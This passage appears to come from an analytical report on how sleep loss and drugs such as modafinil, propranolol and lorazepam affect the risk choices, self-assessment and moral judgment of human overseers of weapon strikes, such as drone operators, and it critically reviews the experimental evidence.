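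These papers almost certainly describe one group of volunteers. The balloon and planning papers both report 29 men and 25 women aged 18 to 36, with identical group sizes. The card paper and *Executive functions and the ability to sustain vigilance during sleep loss* also have 54 participants, and the reaction-time results in *Effects of dextroamphetamine, caffeine and modafinil* cover 53, with one person fewer on modafinil. A paper on humour used the same drugs and doses. PsyPost reported that modafinil helped people spot the joke in cartoons, but that no drug helped with verbal jokes.

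Counting each paper as a separate experiment would therefore overrate the evidence. If this group was unusual, every paper would share the fault, and a team that runs many tests on a few people will find some differences by chance. But the overlap strengthens the comparison between tests, because the same people whose reactions recovered kept choosing bad decks on the same night.

The groups were also too small to rule out that the drugs improved card choices. With 12 people on a drug and 14 on placebo, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a benefit of about 1.1 standard deviations or more. *Caffeine effects on risky decision making after 75 hours of sleep deprivation* (2007) adds some evidence that caffeine doesn't help. In that study, 26 people played the card game when rested and after 51 and 75 hours awake, and 12 of them took four 200 mg doses of caffeine each night. Both groups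 chose worse than they had when rested, caffeine made no significant difference, and the extra night without sleep didn't make their choices significantly worse.

### Feeling rested and choosing badly

An overseer in the same state as the volunteers on modafinil would feel fairly awake and respond quickly to alerts. Colleagues would see nothing wrong, and the overseer would probably pass a fatigue test based on reaction time. The overseer might still prefer an option whose early gains are outweighed by later losses.

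A strike can resemble one of the bad decks, because the reward is immediate, when the launcher explodes on the screen, while harm from a mistake is rare and may not become known for days. Sleep loss seems to make such choices harder to resist. *Sleep deprivation elevates expectation of gains and attenuates response to losses* (2007) reports that after 24 hours awake, people's brains responded to gambles as if they expected more from a win, and responded less to losses. This agrees with the blunted response to feedback that Whitney and colleagues found.

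The researchers at Walter Reed attribute the result to impairment of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that combines emotion with reasoning. They think the card task depends on this region and that stimulants restore alertness without restoring it. That is plausible, but the experiment measured choices and did not record brain activity. A simpler explanation is that the players failed to learn from their losses, which impairment in many brain regions could cause.

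The comparison with weapons is also limited, because card players start out ignorant and learn from a hundred outcomes, whereas a trained operator starts with rules, briefings and experience, and decides about one lorry. The card result is therefore better evidence of how well an overseer can learn over a campaign which kinds of strike go wrong than of how well they make any single decision. The volunteers also took the drugs only on the second sleepless night. A tablet after 17 hours awake might improve judgment more, although the volunteers' card choices were already poor at 23 hours.

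*Sleep deprivation*, a 2026 review of the effects of sleep loss and their treatment, reports that modafinil improves risk judgment in sleep-deprived pilots. But it also warns that repeated doses may not prevent decline during a long period awake and could make people overconfident.

### Why experiments disagree about risk

Two literature reviews found that sleep loss increased risk-taking in more studies than it reduced it. Gibbons and colleagues cite one that found an increase in 25 of 32 studies. *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making* (Agyapong-Opoku, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2025) reviewed 25 studies published since 2014. Nine found riskier choices, six found no significant effect on decisions and one found more caution. This review does not include the Walter Reed trial, whose volunteers were cautious, because the trial is older.

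Such counts are a rough guide, because they give a study of 20 people the same weight as one of 500, and because journals may be less likely to publish studies that found no effect. Most of the samples in the 2025 review had fewer than 75 people.

The length of the sleep loss explains part of the conflict. In *Caffeine protects against increased risk-taking propensity during severe sleep deprivation* (2011), 25 people played the balloon game during 75 hours awake. After 51 hours, neither the 13 on placebo nor the 12 on caffeine had changed significantly. By 75 hours, the placebo group was bursting more balloons than when rested, while the caffeine group was still at its rested level. Killgore, who led the study, suggested to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine that the effect of sleep loss on risk-taking may not be linear. Across the two Walter Reed experiments, people were more cautious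 at 46 hours, unchanged at 51 and, without caffeine, more reckless at 75.

But duration can't be the whole explanation, because experiments with shorter periods awake also disagree. In *Time of Day and Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risky Decision Making*, a 2024 study, 13 people played repeatedly during 39 hours awake and took less risk at 29.5 hours than around midday before the sleepless night. Chinese researchers cited in the 2025 review found more risk-taking on the same game after about 36 hours. *Acute sleep deprivation disrupts emotion, cognition, inflammation, and cortisol* reports no significant change in the balloons people pumped or burst, although they responded about twice as fast. An overseer who takes the same risks in half the time may be thinking less about each one.

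Several short nights may affect risk-taking differently from one sleepless night. In an Italian study in the review, one night without sleep did not significantly change risk-taking, but five nights of restricted sleep made people more impulsive and their choices riskier. The sleep loss probably has to be substantial to have this effect. A Canadian trial randomly assigned 93 people to sleep an hour less a night for six nights or to keep their normal sleep, and the two groups did similarly on a gambling task. In an American experiment, four nights of six hours' sleep made people quicker to act on impulse but did not change how they gambled. Drone crews' short nights fall somewhere in this range.

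Sleep loss may also affect men and women differently. In another Italian experiment, with 32 people, men made riskier choices after a sleepless night and women made more cautious ones. In an Australian study of 47 people, women were more cautious about possible gains after either kind of sleep loss, and men were more willing to gamble over losses after a night of total deprivation. If that is right, the mix of men and women in a study can affect its results. The 75-hour study had 21 men and four women, while the 44-hour trial was almost evenly split. Both studies of sex differences were small, though, and neither justifies choosing overseers by sex.

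The results depend most on the task. Those from the balloon game conflict, but those from the Iowa cards are more consistent. Before the 2012 paper, *Impaired decision making following 49 h of sleep deprivation* had already found that 34 people drifted towards the bad decks. These experiments come from one research group, but the 2025 review includes a Chinese study in which 107 nurses also made worse choices after a night shift. A Brazilian experiment that cut a single night's sleep by only three hours found no such effect. The evidence that sleep loss worsens decisions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes people want more or less risk.

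In one of the Australian experiments in the review, people estimated a probability by combining two sources of information. After four nights with four hours in bed, they relied less on both. An operator has to combine evidence in a similar way. Suppose the software identifies a lorry as a rocket launcher and has been right about nine in ten lorries like it, but the video shows something three times as likely with furniture as with rockets. The odds that the lorry is a launcher fall from 9:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75 per cent. An operator who gave each piece of evidence half its proper weight, on a logarithmic scale, would put the odds at about 1.7:1, or 63 per cent. Whether that led to a wrong strike or a missed launcher would depend on how certain the operator had to be before striking.

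Bad risk decisions are hard to correct with a general instruction if fatigue affects overseers differently. If tired overseers always became reckless, a commander could tell them to demand more evidence at night. But if some become reckless, others timid, and many just worse at combining evidence, the same instruction would help some and make others miss real launchers.

### Whether tired people know they are impaired

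Holland Michel's "mindful" control requires people to recognise when they are too tired to decide well. In *The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (2025), Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues tested how well people can do this after one night awake. Half of their 182 volunteers stayed up all night and half slept. The next day everyone took five short phone tests of attention, arithmetic, memory and mental control, and rated their own performance from 1 to 9 after each one.

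The sleepless volunteers knew that something was wrong and rated themselves lower, with 51 per cent of their ratings at or above the overall median, compared with 68 per cent of the rested group's. But their ratings were a poor guide to who had done well. Sundelin and colleagues checked whether each person's rating fell on the same side of the median as their score. It did 55 per cent of the time for sleepless people and 59 per cent for rested people, where guessing would give 50.

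A night awake therefore did little damage to self-assessment, mainly because people's ratings were already close to guesswork. The study also compared people with one another, whereas an overseer needs to know how far they have fallen below their own usual standard. Familiarity may help them judge this. Sundelin and colleagues note that drivers who feel sleepy and unable to drive well usually are driving worse, though it is less clear that they stop driving.

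Self-assessment looks less reliable after several short nights. Goel, Rao and colleagues conclude from sleep-restriction experiments that impairment builds up to severe levels without the person being fully aware of it, as it did in the two-week experiment that Hudson and colleagues describe. In an experiment that Sundelin and colleagues cite, people were less aware of their own errors after three nights of restricted sleep, but not after one night without sleep. An overseer who has been up all night may be easier to spot than one who has had several short nights, since both the overseer and the supervisor expect trouble.

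People may also misjudge their willingness to take risks. In the 75-hour balloon study, the placebo group burst more balloons by the third night but rated their risk-taking no higher than when rested. The caffeine group rated themselves less inclined to take risks than before, although their play had not changed.

### Modafinil and overconfidence

A drug that removes sleepiness could also remove the warning that sleepiness gives. Baranski and Pigeau (1997) tested this in volunteers kept awake for 64 hours, who did mental addition and a visual judgment task on modafinil (300 mg), amphetamine (20 mg) or a placebo and assessed their own performance. Their assessments were fairly accurate on amphetamine and on the placebo, even though performance on the placebo fell. On modafinil they overestimated how well they were doing, most of all two to four hours after the dose. The operator in the invented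 case approves the strike about four hours after taking the tablet.

The finding has influenced military thinking about modafinil ever since, but later experiments have not clearly repeated it. *Effects of modafinil on cognitive and meta-cognitive performance* (Baranski, Pigeau and colleagues, 2004) followed it up and, according to Van Cutsem and colleagues, found only a trend towards mild overconfidence in people who were not short of sleep. In *Effects of modafinil on simulator driving and self-assessment of driving* (2008), 16 people used a driving simulator after a night awake. Modafinil helped them hold their lane, but did less for their speed control, reactions and the number of times they left the road. On the drug, they also thought they drove better, possibly overestimating the improvement on short trips.

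Van Cutsem and colleagues tested their 11 Belgian student pilots for overconfidence by having them predict their score before each reaction-time test and rate it afterwards. On the placebo, slower students tended to rate themselves lower (correlations of −0.35 before the test and −0.47 after it). On modafinil, this relationship disappeared.

That could mean the drug made the students worse at judging their own performance. But at 4 a.m. the spread of their reaction times was also little more than half as wide as on the placebo, and a correlation usually weakens when there is less variation. The students did rate themselves higher on modafinil, but they were also faster. Van Cutsem and colleagues call for more research, perhaps using war games, on whether overconfidence is a real problem in operations.

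The students also answered a question that a commander might ask, whether they were safe to fly. Seven of the 11 said no at least once on the placebo, and four did so on modafinil. The difference fell just short of statistical significance. Since the drug restored most of their speed, some of that extra confidence was justified. It would be unjustified if they also believed that the drug had restored their judgment of risk, which nobody tested.

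### Tired teams

If people can't judge their own condition, a colleague might do it for them, but a whole crew may be tired together. *Sleep deprivation impairs teamwork, productivity* (Lutton, 2026) reports an experiment by Ellyse Greer of the University of South Australia and colleagues, in which 22 people worked in small teams while staying awake for 62 hours. They scored points by dragging objects across a screen past hidden barriers. Each member could see some barriers that the others couldn't, but had to stop scoring for several seconds to reveal them.

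Team members were helping one another noticeably less by 21 hours awake, and productivity had dropped sharply by 36 hours. The teams still overestimated how well they were working together. The size of the overestimate is hard to judge because the figures in Lutton's article include a score of 10.44 on a ten-point scale. The study was also small, with 22 people in no more than six teams.

Cooperation declined once the players had been awake for about as long as the operator in the invented case. An analyst in another room who has noticed children near the road might, like the players, be slower to stop their own work and say so. The operator might then take the analyst's silence for agreement.

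Other evidence is more favourable to teams. Safety+Health's *Researchers suggest working in a team when fatigued* describes a study of cadets in which tired individuals did worse than alert ones, but tired teams did as well as alert teams. The researchers suggested that some members withstand fatigue better and compensate for the rest. Greer's volunteers stayed awake for much longer and lost points by helping. Two overseers who share a screen and a task, with no reason to compete, are closer to the cadets' situation, provided that at least one still notices what the other misses.

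## Moral judgment after sleep loss and under drugs

An operator who has noticed the lorry, checked the software's label and estimated the chance of error still has to decide whether killing the people in it, and perhaps some villagers, is justified. Researchers can't let volunteers make that decision in a laboratory, so most give them imagined dilemmas instead, and a few use a questionnaire about the reasons people consider important.

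### How researchers test moral judgment

In the best-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. In one version, pulling a lever diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Most people accept pulling the lever but reject pushing the man, though both trade one life for five. In *Daytime REM sleep affects emotional experience but not decision choices*, Cellini, Lotto and colleagues (2017) gave 60 young adults several dilemmas of each kind in the morning and again in the afternoon. In the morning, the three groups of participants chose to sacrifice one person in 56 to 60 per cent of the lever dilemmas and in 6 to 14 per cent of the footbridge ones.

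Psychologists call a dilemma personal if saving several people requires directly harming one person at close quarters, and impersonal if the harm is indirect. In one personal dilemma, enemy soldiers are searching a house while villagers hide in the cellar, and a baby starts to cry. The parent can save the others only by smothering the child, whom the soldiers would otherwise kill too. Volunteers say whether the act is acceptable, whether they would do it, or both, and a computer records how long they take.

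The Defining Issues Test measures the reasons behind people's moral judgments more than the judgments themselves. Volunteers read five dilemmas. For each one, they rate the importance of 12 considerations and rank the top four. In an invented example, a nurse could help a patient by breaking a hospital rule. A volunteer might care most about whether the nurse would lose the job (personal interest), whether the hospital could function if staff ignored its rules (maintaining norms), or whether the rule treats patients fairly (principle). The principled score is a percentage showing how heavily a person's ranking relies on principle. Some of the 12 considerations are meaningless, to catch people who choose without thinking about the content.

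The scoring is based on a theory of moral development that treats reasoning from principles as the most mature kind. Someone who thinks soldiers should stick to the rules, especially when tired, need not agree that a lower score means worse judgment.

### Emotion and deliberation

Many of these experiments test a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene. According to Greene, the thought of harming someone at close quarters triggers an immediate emotional aversion, which leads people to refuse. If the aversion is weak, or if they deliberate hard enough to overcome it, they compare the numbers and accept harming some people to save more. Researchers call a refusal on principle "deontological" and a judgment based on the total outcome "utilitarian".

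Several findings support the theory. Personal dilemmas activate brain regions involved in emotion more than impersonal ones do. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region the Walter Reed researchers suspected of causing poor card choices, accept sacrifices in personal dilemmas unusually often. In an experiment that Cellini and colleagues describe, people who had just watched a five-minute comedy clip were more willing to push the man off the footbridge.

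Other results count against this account. If deliberation leads people to accept trade-offs, people who deliberate less should accept fewer. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) combined 44 studies, with 14,003 participants, that varied how much people could deliberate, for example by rushing them or giving them something else to think about. On average, people who deliberated less did accept fewer trade-offs, but the difference could have been due to chance, even in personal dilemmas alone. In *How Large Is the Role of Emotion in Judgments of Moral Dilemmas?*, 261 people felt more guilt and hostility after reading either personal or impersonal dilemmas.

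Sleep loss could impair deliberation and blunt emotion. The theory predicts that a tired overseer would refuse more trade-offs because of the first effect and accept more because of the second, but it doesn't predict which effect is larger. Rehren's result suggests that poorer deliberation alone may not change a tired person's verdicts much.

### Two nights without sleep

*The effects of 53 hours of sleep deprivation on moral judgment* (2007), by William Killgore and colleagues at Walter Reed, reports the first experiment on the question. They gave dilemmas to 26 healthy adults, 21 of them men, when rested and again after 53 hours awake. Without sleep, the volunteers took longer over personal dilemmas than they had when rested, but not significantly longer over impersonal or non-moral ones. General sleepiness would have slowed all three, so the difficulty seems specific to emotional choices.

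The slowing was also one-sided, according to *Sleep Loss And Moral Judgment* (2007), a post on the anonymous blog The Last Psychiatrist that quotes the paper. Rested people took about as long to call an act appropriate as to call it inappropriate. After 53 hours awake, they found it significantly harder to call a personal act appropriate. If this carried over to weapons, a tired operator who had to approve a strike would hesitate and might run out of time, while a tired supervisor who had to stop one would object about as quickly as when rested.

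That is not reassuring, because the tired volunteers also called the acts appropriate more often. According to the blog, volunteers with average emotional intelligence called 2 of 10 acts appropriate when rested and 4 of 10 when sleepless. Those with high emotional intelligence did not change. A questionnaire measures emotional intelligence by asking people how well they understand and manage feelings. Caffeine did not reverse the effects of sleep loss on moral judgment.

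The blogger concludes that people who are clear about their beliefs keep them, and that anyone whose moral judgments change after 53 hours awake has a problem other than sleep. But sleep loss can also lower emotional intelligence. *Sleep deprivation reduces perceived emotional intelligence* (2008) reports that scores on the same questionnaire fell in 26 volunteers, possibly the same people, after 55.5 hours awake. The groups within a sample of 26 are also very small, so any difference between them is uncertain.

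The operator in the invented case has been awake for 20 hours rather than 53. The nearest comparison is a 2012 Italian experiment by Tempesta and colleagues, in which people who had been awake for 26 hours took no longer than usual to respond to personal moral dilemmas. But they took the test at 10 a.m., when the body clock promotes alertness more than it does at 4 a.m.

Moral ratings can also change over an ordinary day. In a study by Cellini and colleagues, volunteers rated sacrifices as less acceptable at 5 p.m. than at 9 a.m., whether or not they had napped, but chose to make them just as often. In everyday dilemmas about lying and stealing, they chose the dishonest option more often in the afternoon. They were not short of sleep, so time of day or familiarity with the test must explain the change. The same factors could explain part of the change at Walter Reed, where everyone took the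 rested test first.

### Short nights and night shifts

Drone crews are more likely to have several short nights than to go entirely without sleep. Olsen, Pallesen and Eid (2010), in *The Impact of Partial Sleep Deprivation on Moral Reasoning in Military Officers*, gave the Defining Issues Test to Norwegian cadets when rested and after five days with about two and a half hours' sleep a day. When short of sleep, the cadets relied less on principles and more on rules, and made more self-serving judgments.

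The cadets who reasoned most from principle when rested lost the most after sleep loss. Their principled score averaged 51.4 when rested, compared with 35.4 for all the cadets. Part of their larger fall may be statistical, because people who score unusually high on one day tend to score closer to their normal level on another, however they have slept. The pattern also seems opposite to the one among the Walter Reed volunteers, where the people with the most emotional intelligence changed least. A commander therefore could not tell from these results which test would identify overseers whose moral judgment withstands sleep loss.

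An ordinary night shift has a smaller effect. *Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* (Sunde, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested 30 young adults, most of them students, who worked three simulated night shifts in a row on two occasions. They took the Defining Issues Test at 3.30 a.m. on the second night, after about six hours of daytime sleep, and also during the day, three days after their last shift.

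The average principled score was 45.9 at night and 51.3 by day. The score for maintaining norms was higher at night, at 26.8 against 23.0, and the score for personal interest barely differed. Time of day explained about 3 per cent of the variation in principled scores, far less than the differences between individuals. Some of the difference between night and day may come from practice, since everyone took the daytime test last.

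Sunde and colleagues also compared warm and bluish lighting. Principled scores were clearly below the daytime level only in warm light. However, scores under the two kinds of light did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence for changing the lighting in a command post.

People can weigh a moral problem only if they think of it, and sleep loss seems to make them less likely to do so. Olsen, Pallesen and Espevik (2013), in *The impact of partial sleep deprivation on military naval officers' ability*, tested 62 Norwegian naval cadets on simulated attacks, once rested and once after five days of sleeping about two and a half hours a day. The cadets received an intelligence briefing and had 20 minutes to plan, followed by ten minutes on the simulated bridge to write down every tactical and moral problem that might arise.

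A problem counted as moral if it concerned the principles of just war, such as attacking only enemy fighters or keeping civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. One typical answer was that the crew might not get good enough target data to tell enemies from local people. Raters who did not know which cadets were tired judged how likely and how serious each problem would be.

| What the cadets wrote down | Rested | Short of sleep | Fall |
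|---|---|---|---|
| Number of moral problems | 2.96 | 2.02 | 32% |
| Total importance of moral problems | 12.50 | 8.02 | 36% |
| Number of tactical problems | 4.70 | 3.51 | 25% |
| Total importance of tactical problems | 17.79 | 11.66 | 34% |

The average importance of each problem did not change significantly. Olsen and colleagues suggest that training had made recognizing obvious dangers, such as harm to bystanders, almost automatic, so the tired cadets still listed those but fewer of the others. Moral and tactical foresight declined by similar amounts, so sleep loss seems to have reduced the cadets' ability to imagine what could go wrong without especially affecting their concern for civilians.

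This is the sleep experiment most relevant to weapons, because the volunteers were military, the setting was an attack, and the task was part of the job. It applies to commanders who set limits before an attack as much as to operators who approve one. The cadets took the test in the early afternoon, so a staff that plans before dawn might do worse. Nobody measured whether the cadets who listed fewer problems went on to run worse attacks.

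Less sleep may also make people less honest. Agyapong-Opoku and colleagues describe a study in which participants cheated more after sleeping five or six hours a night for a week. Cheating for gain is very different from approving a strike, but honesty matters when an overseer has to report a mistake.

### Propranolol and the reluctance to harm

If people refuse to harm others because the thought upsets them, a drug that calms the body should make them refuse less. Terbeck, Kahane and colleagues tested this in *Beta adrenergic blockade reduces utilitarian judgement* (2013), a double-blind study in which 40 healthy volunteers took either 40 mg of propranolol or a placebo. Ninety minutes later, the volunteers read 15 personal and 5 impersonal dilemmas. They rated from 0 to 5 how acceptable each act was and whether they would do it.

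The volunteers on propranolol rated personal harm as less acceptable than the placebo group did, averaging 0.27 versus 0.43 on a logarithmic scale. Judging from the untransformed averages, these figures correspond to ratings of about 1.9 and 2.7 out of 5. The groups did not differ significantly on impersonal dilemmas.

The drug group was also more decided. It gave middling ratings of 2 or 3 to 29.3 per cent of personal dilemmas, against 40.7 per cent in the placebo group. It took about 6.5 seconds to rate a personal act, a second less than the placebo group. But the two groups were equally willing to carry out the acts themselves. Terbeck and colleagues suggest that most people were already so unwilling that the drug could hardly reduce their willingness further.

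This contradicts the theory that emotional arousal drives refusals, because the drug slowed people's hearts yet refusals grew stronger. Emotion could still be involved, since feelings such as guilt may depend less on bodily arousal. Terbeck and colleagues think the drug made people more averse to harming someone directly, which fits other evidence that propranolol reduces aggression. They also consider whether it blurred the difference between large and small losses, as it did in a gambling experiment, so that five deaths seemed little worse than one. But then answers to the impersonal dilemmas should have changed too, and they did not.

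The experiment had only 20 people in each group. If the drug did nothing, a gap this large in the ratings would appear about 4 times in 100. The researchers also dropped three outlying scores, all from the placebo group. If those scores were low, dropping them widened the gap. *Noradrenaline effects on social behaviour, intergroup relations, and moral decisions* (Terbeck, Savulescu and colleagues, 2016), a review of the field published three years later, described no replication, and none appears to have followed.

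Giving a healthy student a single tablet also differs from the usual case of someone who has taken propranolol for years for blood pressure. If the finding does hold for overseers, they might be more reluctant to kill, but they might also decide sooner and be less likely to look at the video again. Terbeck and colleagues interpret the faster, firmer answers as a sign that people deliberated less.

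### Lorazepam, citalopram and levodopa

Lorazepam, a sedative for anxiety, has the effect that Terbeck and colleagues expected from propranolol. In *Negative emotionality downregulation affects moral choice but not moral judgement of harm*, Martinez, Chou and colleagues (2024) gave 41 volunteers 0.5 mg of lorazepam on one day and a placebo on another. The table shows how often the volunteers said yes to the proposed act.

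| Type of dilemma | Placebo (%) | Lorazepam (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, all | 33.6 | 40.3 |
| Personal, victim would otherwise live | 22.6 | 28.2 |
| Personal, victim would die anyway | 48.9 | 58.8 |
| Impersonal | 63.9 | 48.3 |
| No moral question | 63.7 | 55.3 |

The increases for personal dilemmas were statistically significant and agree with an earlier experiment by Perkins and colleagues, in which people endorsed direct harm more often at higher doses of lorazepam. The fall for impersonal dilemmas narrowly missed significance, but it was more than twice as large as the overall rise for personal ones. If the fall is real, the theory doesn't explain it, because calmer people should not become less willing to pull a lever.

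In a second experiment with 31 people, lorazepam changed answers about what the volunteers themselves should do more than answers about what someone else should do. Propranolol had changed ratings of acceptability but not people's willingness to act. Lorazepam's effect would matter more for an overseer, who has to act, and crews might take drugs like it for anxiety or sleep. Ambien, the prescription sleeping pill that American drone crew members named most often, acts on the same family of brain receptors as lorazepam, though that doesn't show that it changes moral choices.

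All these answers concern imaginary people. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) warn that such answers do not necessarily predict what people do, so they used real pain. Volunteers made 172 choices between options that combined different amounts of money and mildly painful electric shocks. The shocks would go either to the volunteer or to an anonymous stranger. At the end, the researchers carried out one of the choices.

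Crockett and colleagues described the choices with a formula. Leaving out its extra weight for losses, the value of switching to another option is

ΔV = (1 − κ)Δm − κΔs

where Δm is the extra money, Δs the number of extra shocks, and κ, between 0 and 1, is how heavily the person weighs pain. The person is undecided when ΔV is zero, so the price of one shock is κ/(1 − κ). With money in pounds, a κ of 0.31 gives a price of about 45p, and a κ of 0.42 gives about 72p.

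Citalopram, a common antidepressant that raises levels of the brain chemical serotonin, produced a rise of roughly that size. Among 89 volunteers, those on placebo had to be paid 44p to give a stranger one more shock, and those on citalopram 73p. The payment they needed to take another shock themselves also rose, from 35p to 60p.

Levodopa, which the brain turns into dopamine, had a weaker and less desirable effect in another 86 people. Volunteers demanded more money to shock a stranger than to shock themselves on placebo but not on levodopa, and on levodopa they gave the stranger about ten more shocks over the experiment. Single doses in healthy people may not predict the effects of long treatment, so neither result shows how an overseer who takes citalopram for depression would judge a strike.

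### Amphetamine and modafinil

There appear to be no published experiments on moral judgment under amphetamine or modafinil. Caffeine seems to be the only stimulant tested on these dilemmas in sleep-deprived people, in the Walter Reed experiment.

In *Beyond attention*, Kappes, Cohn and colleagues (2026) found that people cheated less on methylphenidate (Ritalin), a stimulant that works partly like amphetamine, than on placebo. They gave 151 volunteers methylphenidate, another drug or a placebo. Each volunteer rolled a die 25 times in private and reported the results, earning £1 for each winning roll. Honest reports would show wins about half the time. Changes in mood or attention did not explain the difference between the methylphenidate and placebo groups. The levodopa result might suggest that amphetamine and modafinil make people care less about others, since they also raise dopamine,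 but this result points the other way.

Kappes and colleagues also point out that drugs which raise dopamine in different ways have changed social behaviour in opposite directions. Amphetamine's chemistry is therefore a poor guide to how it would affect an overseer's moral judgment. Testing honesty about dice also doesn't measure judgment about killing.

The closest work on sleep-deprived people is *The effects of modafinil, caffeine, and dextroamphetamine on judgments* (2008), in which volunteers judged emotional expressions after 47 hours awake. Recognising other people's emotions may contribute to moral judgment, but it is a different skill.

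In the Walter Reed card experiment, stimulants did not improve sleepless people's choices. Killgore attributed those poor choices and the slower moral judgments to the same brain region. If that is right, a stimulant might restore an overseer's alertness but leave their judgments about direct harm slow or unusually permissive. Researchers could test this by giving sleepless people either a stimulant or a placebo before a set of moral dilemmas, which would be no harder than the reaction-time trials they have already run.

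### What "worse" means when nobody agrees on the answer

Researchers cannot score answers to moral dilemmas as right or wrong the way they can score missed signals as errors. Killgore told the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) that the 2007 results showed only slower answers and a more permissive style, not a decline in "morality", and that science cannot determine the correct choice. Olsen and colleagues later cited the experiment as showing increased approval of difficult acts, while *Battlefield ethics training*, a paper on teaching ethics during military exercises, cited it as showing slower decisions with no loss of quality.

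Some judgments about strikes are wrong by any lawful army's standard, such as approving an attack on people the operator knows to be civilians. Dilemma studies mostly avoid such clear cases. Terbeck and colleagues classed 13 of their 15 personal dilemmas as "high conflict", meaning that people disagree on the answer. We cannot tell from such dilemmas whether a tired overseer would start to approve clearly unlawful strikes.

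A person's own rested judgment is another possible standard. An operator who approves a strike at 4 a.m. that they would have rejected at noon has departed from their own values, whether or not the strike was right. This standard suits a theory in which control requires the decision to be the person's own. But rested judgments also vary, as the difference between morning and afternoon ratings shows, and a person's rested view may be the mistaken one.

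Greater reliance on rules is particularly hard to classify. It counts as less mature reasoning on the Defining Issues Test, but it may be the safest way for an overseer to fail, since the laws of war and the rules of engagement (a force's own orders on when its members may fire) already contain a good deal of moral thinking. One suggestion from the 2010 cadet study was to build moral standards into rules so that tired people who fall back on them still judge soundly. This would help least in cases that the rule-writers did not foresee. A moral agent is most useful in those cases, because a strike can be permissible under every rule and still be one that a thoughtful person would refuse.

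A drug can also have conflicting effects on judgment. According to the 2016 review, propranolol made people more averse to direct harm and, in a separate test, weakened their automatic racial associations. An overseer on the drug might be less biased about who looks hostile but also less inclined to deliberate.

### From a trolley to a strike

The rule of proportionality in the laws of war, which forbids excessive harm to civilians, resembles a trolley dilemma because it weighs some lives against a larger gain. It most resembles the lever version, because an operator kills from a distance by pressing a button and any civilian deaths are a side effect. In the footbridge version, a man's death is the means of stopping the trolley.

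Sleep loss and propranolol clearly affected judgments only in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case. If ordering a strike is psychologically like pulling a lever, these results give little reason to expect tired or medicated overseers to judge it differently. A drone operator who has watched a family on video for hours might react more as people do to the footbridge, but nobody appears to have tested dilemmas of that kind on tired or medicated people. Volunteers are also usually sitting safely at a desk, although *It's Harder to Push, When I Have to Push Hard* (Weippert, Rickler and colleagues, 2018) tested men during hard cycling.

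Dilemmas also give the reader the facts, such as how many workmen there are and that they will certainly die. An operator has to estimate these things, and an error can reverse the decision even if the operator's values stay the same.

Suppose the operator's standard is to strike only if it saves more people than the number of civilians it kills. The rockets, if they exist, would kill eight people, and the strike would probably kill two villagers. If the lorry carries furniture, the two people in the cab are also civilians. Let *x* be the probability that the lorry is a launcher. Striking saves 8*x* people on average and kills 2 + 2(1 − *x*) civilians, so it meets the standard when *x* is above 40 per cent. A rested operator who puts *x* at 30 per cent would refuse, while a tired one with the same values who misreads the video and puts *x* at 50 per cent would approve.

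Real proportionality judgments are harder than this because the law compares civilian harm with military advantage, which have no common unit. The sum still shows that a finding about moral verdicts covers only part of the judgment. The naval simulator came closer to the real task by testing what people thought of unprompted. An operator may have to think of the village without a reminder, whereas a dilemma tells the reader about the single workman on the side track.

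The two tasks also differ in the time they allow. Volunteers in the study by Terbeck and colleagues took about seven seconds to rate each personal act, after reading the dilemma at their own pace. Those in the study by Sunde and colleagues spent about half an hour on five dilemmas. An operator with 15 seconds for the whole decision may have only a few of them for the moral judgment. If tired overseers slowed down as the sleepless volunteers did, the deadline would affect them more than rested ones.

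### Changed judgments and unstable ones

Moral judgment can shift consistently or become erratic, and the two have different consequences for control. Suppose an overseer approves two of ten difficult cases when rested. After two nights awake, the overseer approves four, and would approve the same four if shown the cases again. This overseer still applies a standard, though a more permissive one. Another overseer also approves four in ten on average, but has a 40 per cent chance of approving any case, whatever its details. This overseer would give the same answer to a repeated case only 52 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6).

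An erratic overseer has lost more control than a permissive one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require decisions to respond to moral reasons, but an erratic overseer would approve a strike equally often whether it endangered one villager or twenty. A permissive overseer's decisions still depend on the facts. A commander who knew about the shift toward permissiveness could also compensate for it, for instance by lowering the number of civilian deaths that an operator may accept without asking. Such a limit may prevent an erratic overseer's worst approvals, but it would not make that person's approvals more meaningful.

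More control does not always mean fewer deaths. If a drug made every overseer in a campaign slightly more willing to approve strikes, their errors would all be in that direction, and over thousands of decisions those errors could kill many civilians. Erratic overseers would also kill people by mistake, but some of their errors would be refusals of strikes they should have approved.

The existing experiments mostly can't distinguish a more permissive moral standard from more guessing, because volunteers answered each dilemma only once in each condition. Someone who guessed at random would approve about five acts in ten, so the rise from two to four reported at Walter Reed could come from either. Guessing could explain the whole rise only if about two thirds of the answers were guesses, which seems like a lot even after 53 hours awake, but a mixture of the two is plausible.

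The drug results look more like a consistent shift in judgment than like guessing. Guessing would move average ratings towards the middle of the scale, but propranolol moved them away from it and reduced the number of undecided answers. Lorazepam raised approval from 48.9 to 58.8 per cent in dilemmas where the victim would die anyway, whereas guessing would have left it at about 50. Guessing could explain lorazepam's effects on the other two kinds of moral dilemma, where answers moved towards 50 per cent.

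Researchers could distinguish a shift in moral judgment from a loss of control over it by giving tired or medicated overseers each case twice, some hours apart, along with pairs of cases that differ in one morally important respect, such as the number of people in a village. If an overseer answered the repeated cases the same way and the paired cases differently, the judgment would still be under control, even if it had become harsher or more lenient.

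## Holding fire under stress and exhaustion

To hold fire, an operator has to notice that something is wrong with an attack, decide that it should not go ahead, and act on that decision in time. An operator who judges a strike to be wrong may still approve it because they have been ordered to, because their finger is already moving, or because nobody else has objected. Someone who fires on civilians may have failed at any of the three steps, and the remedy depends on which one.

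### How stress changes attention and memory

Acute stress releases hormones in two waves. Adrenaline and noradrenaline come first and fade soon after the threat passes. Cortisol follows, usually peaking in saliva 20 to 30 minutes after the stress begins, and can take an hour or more to settle.

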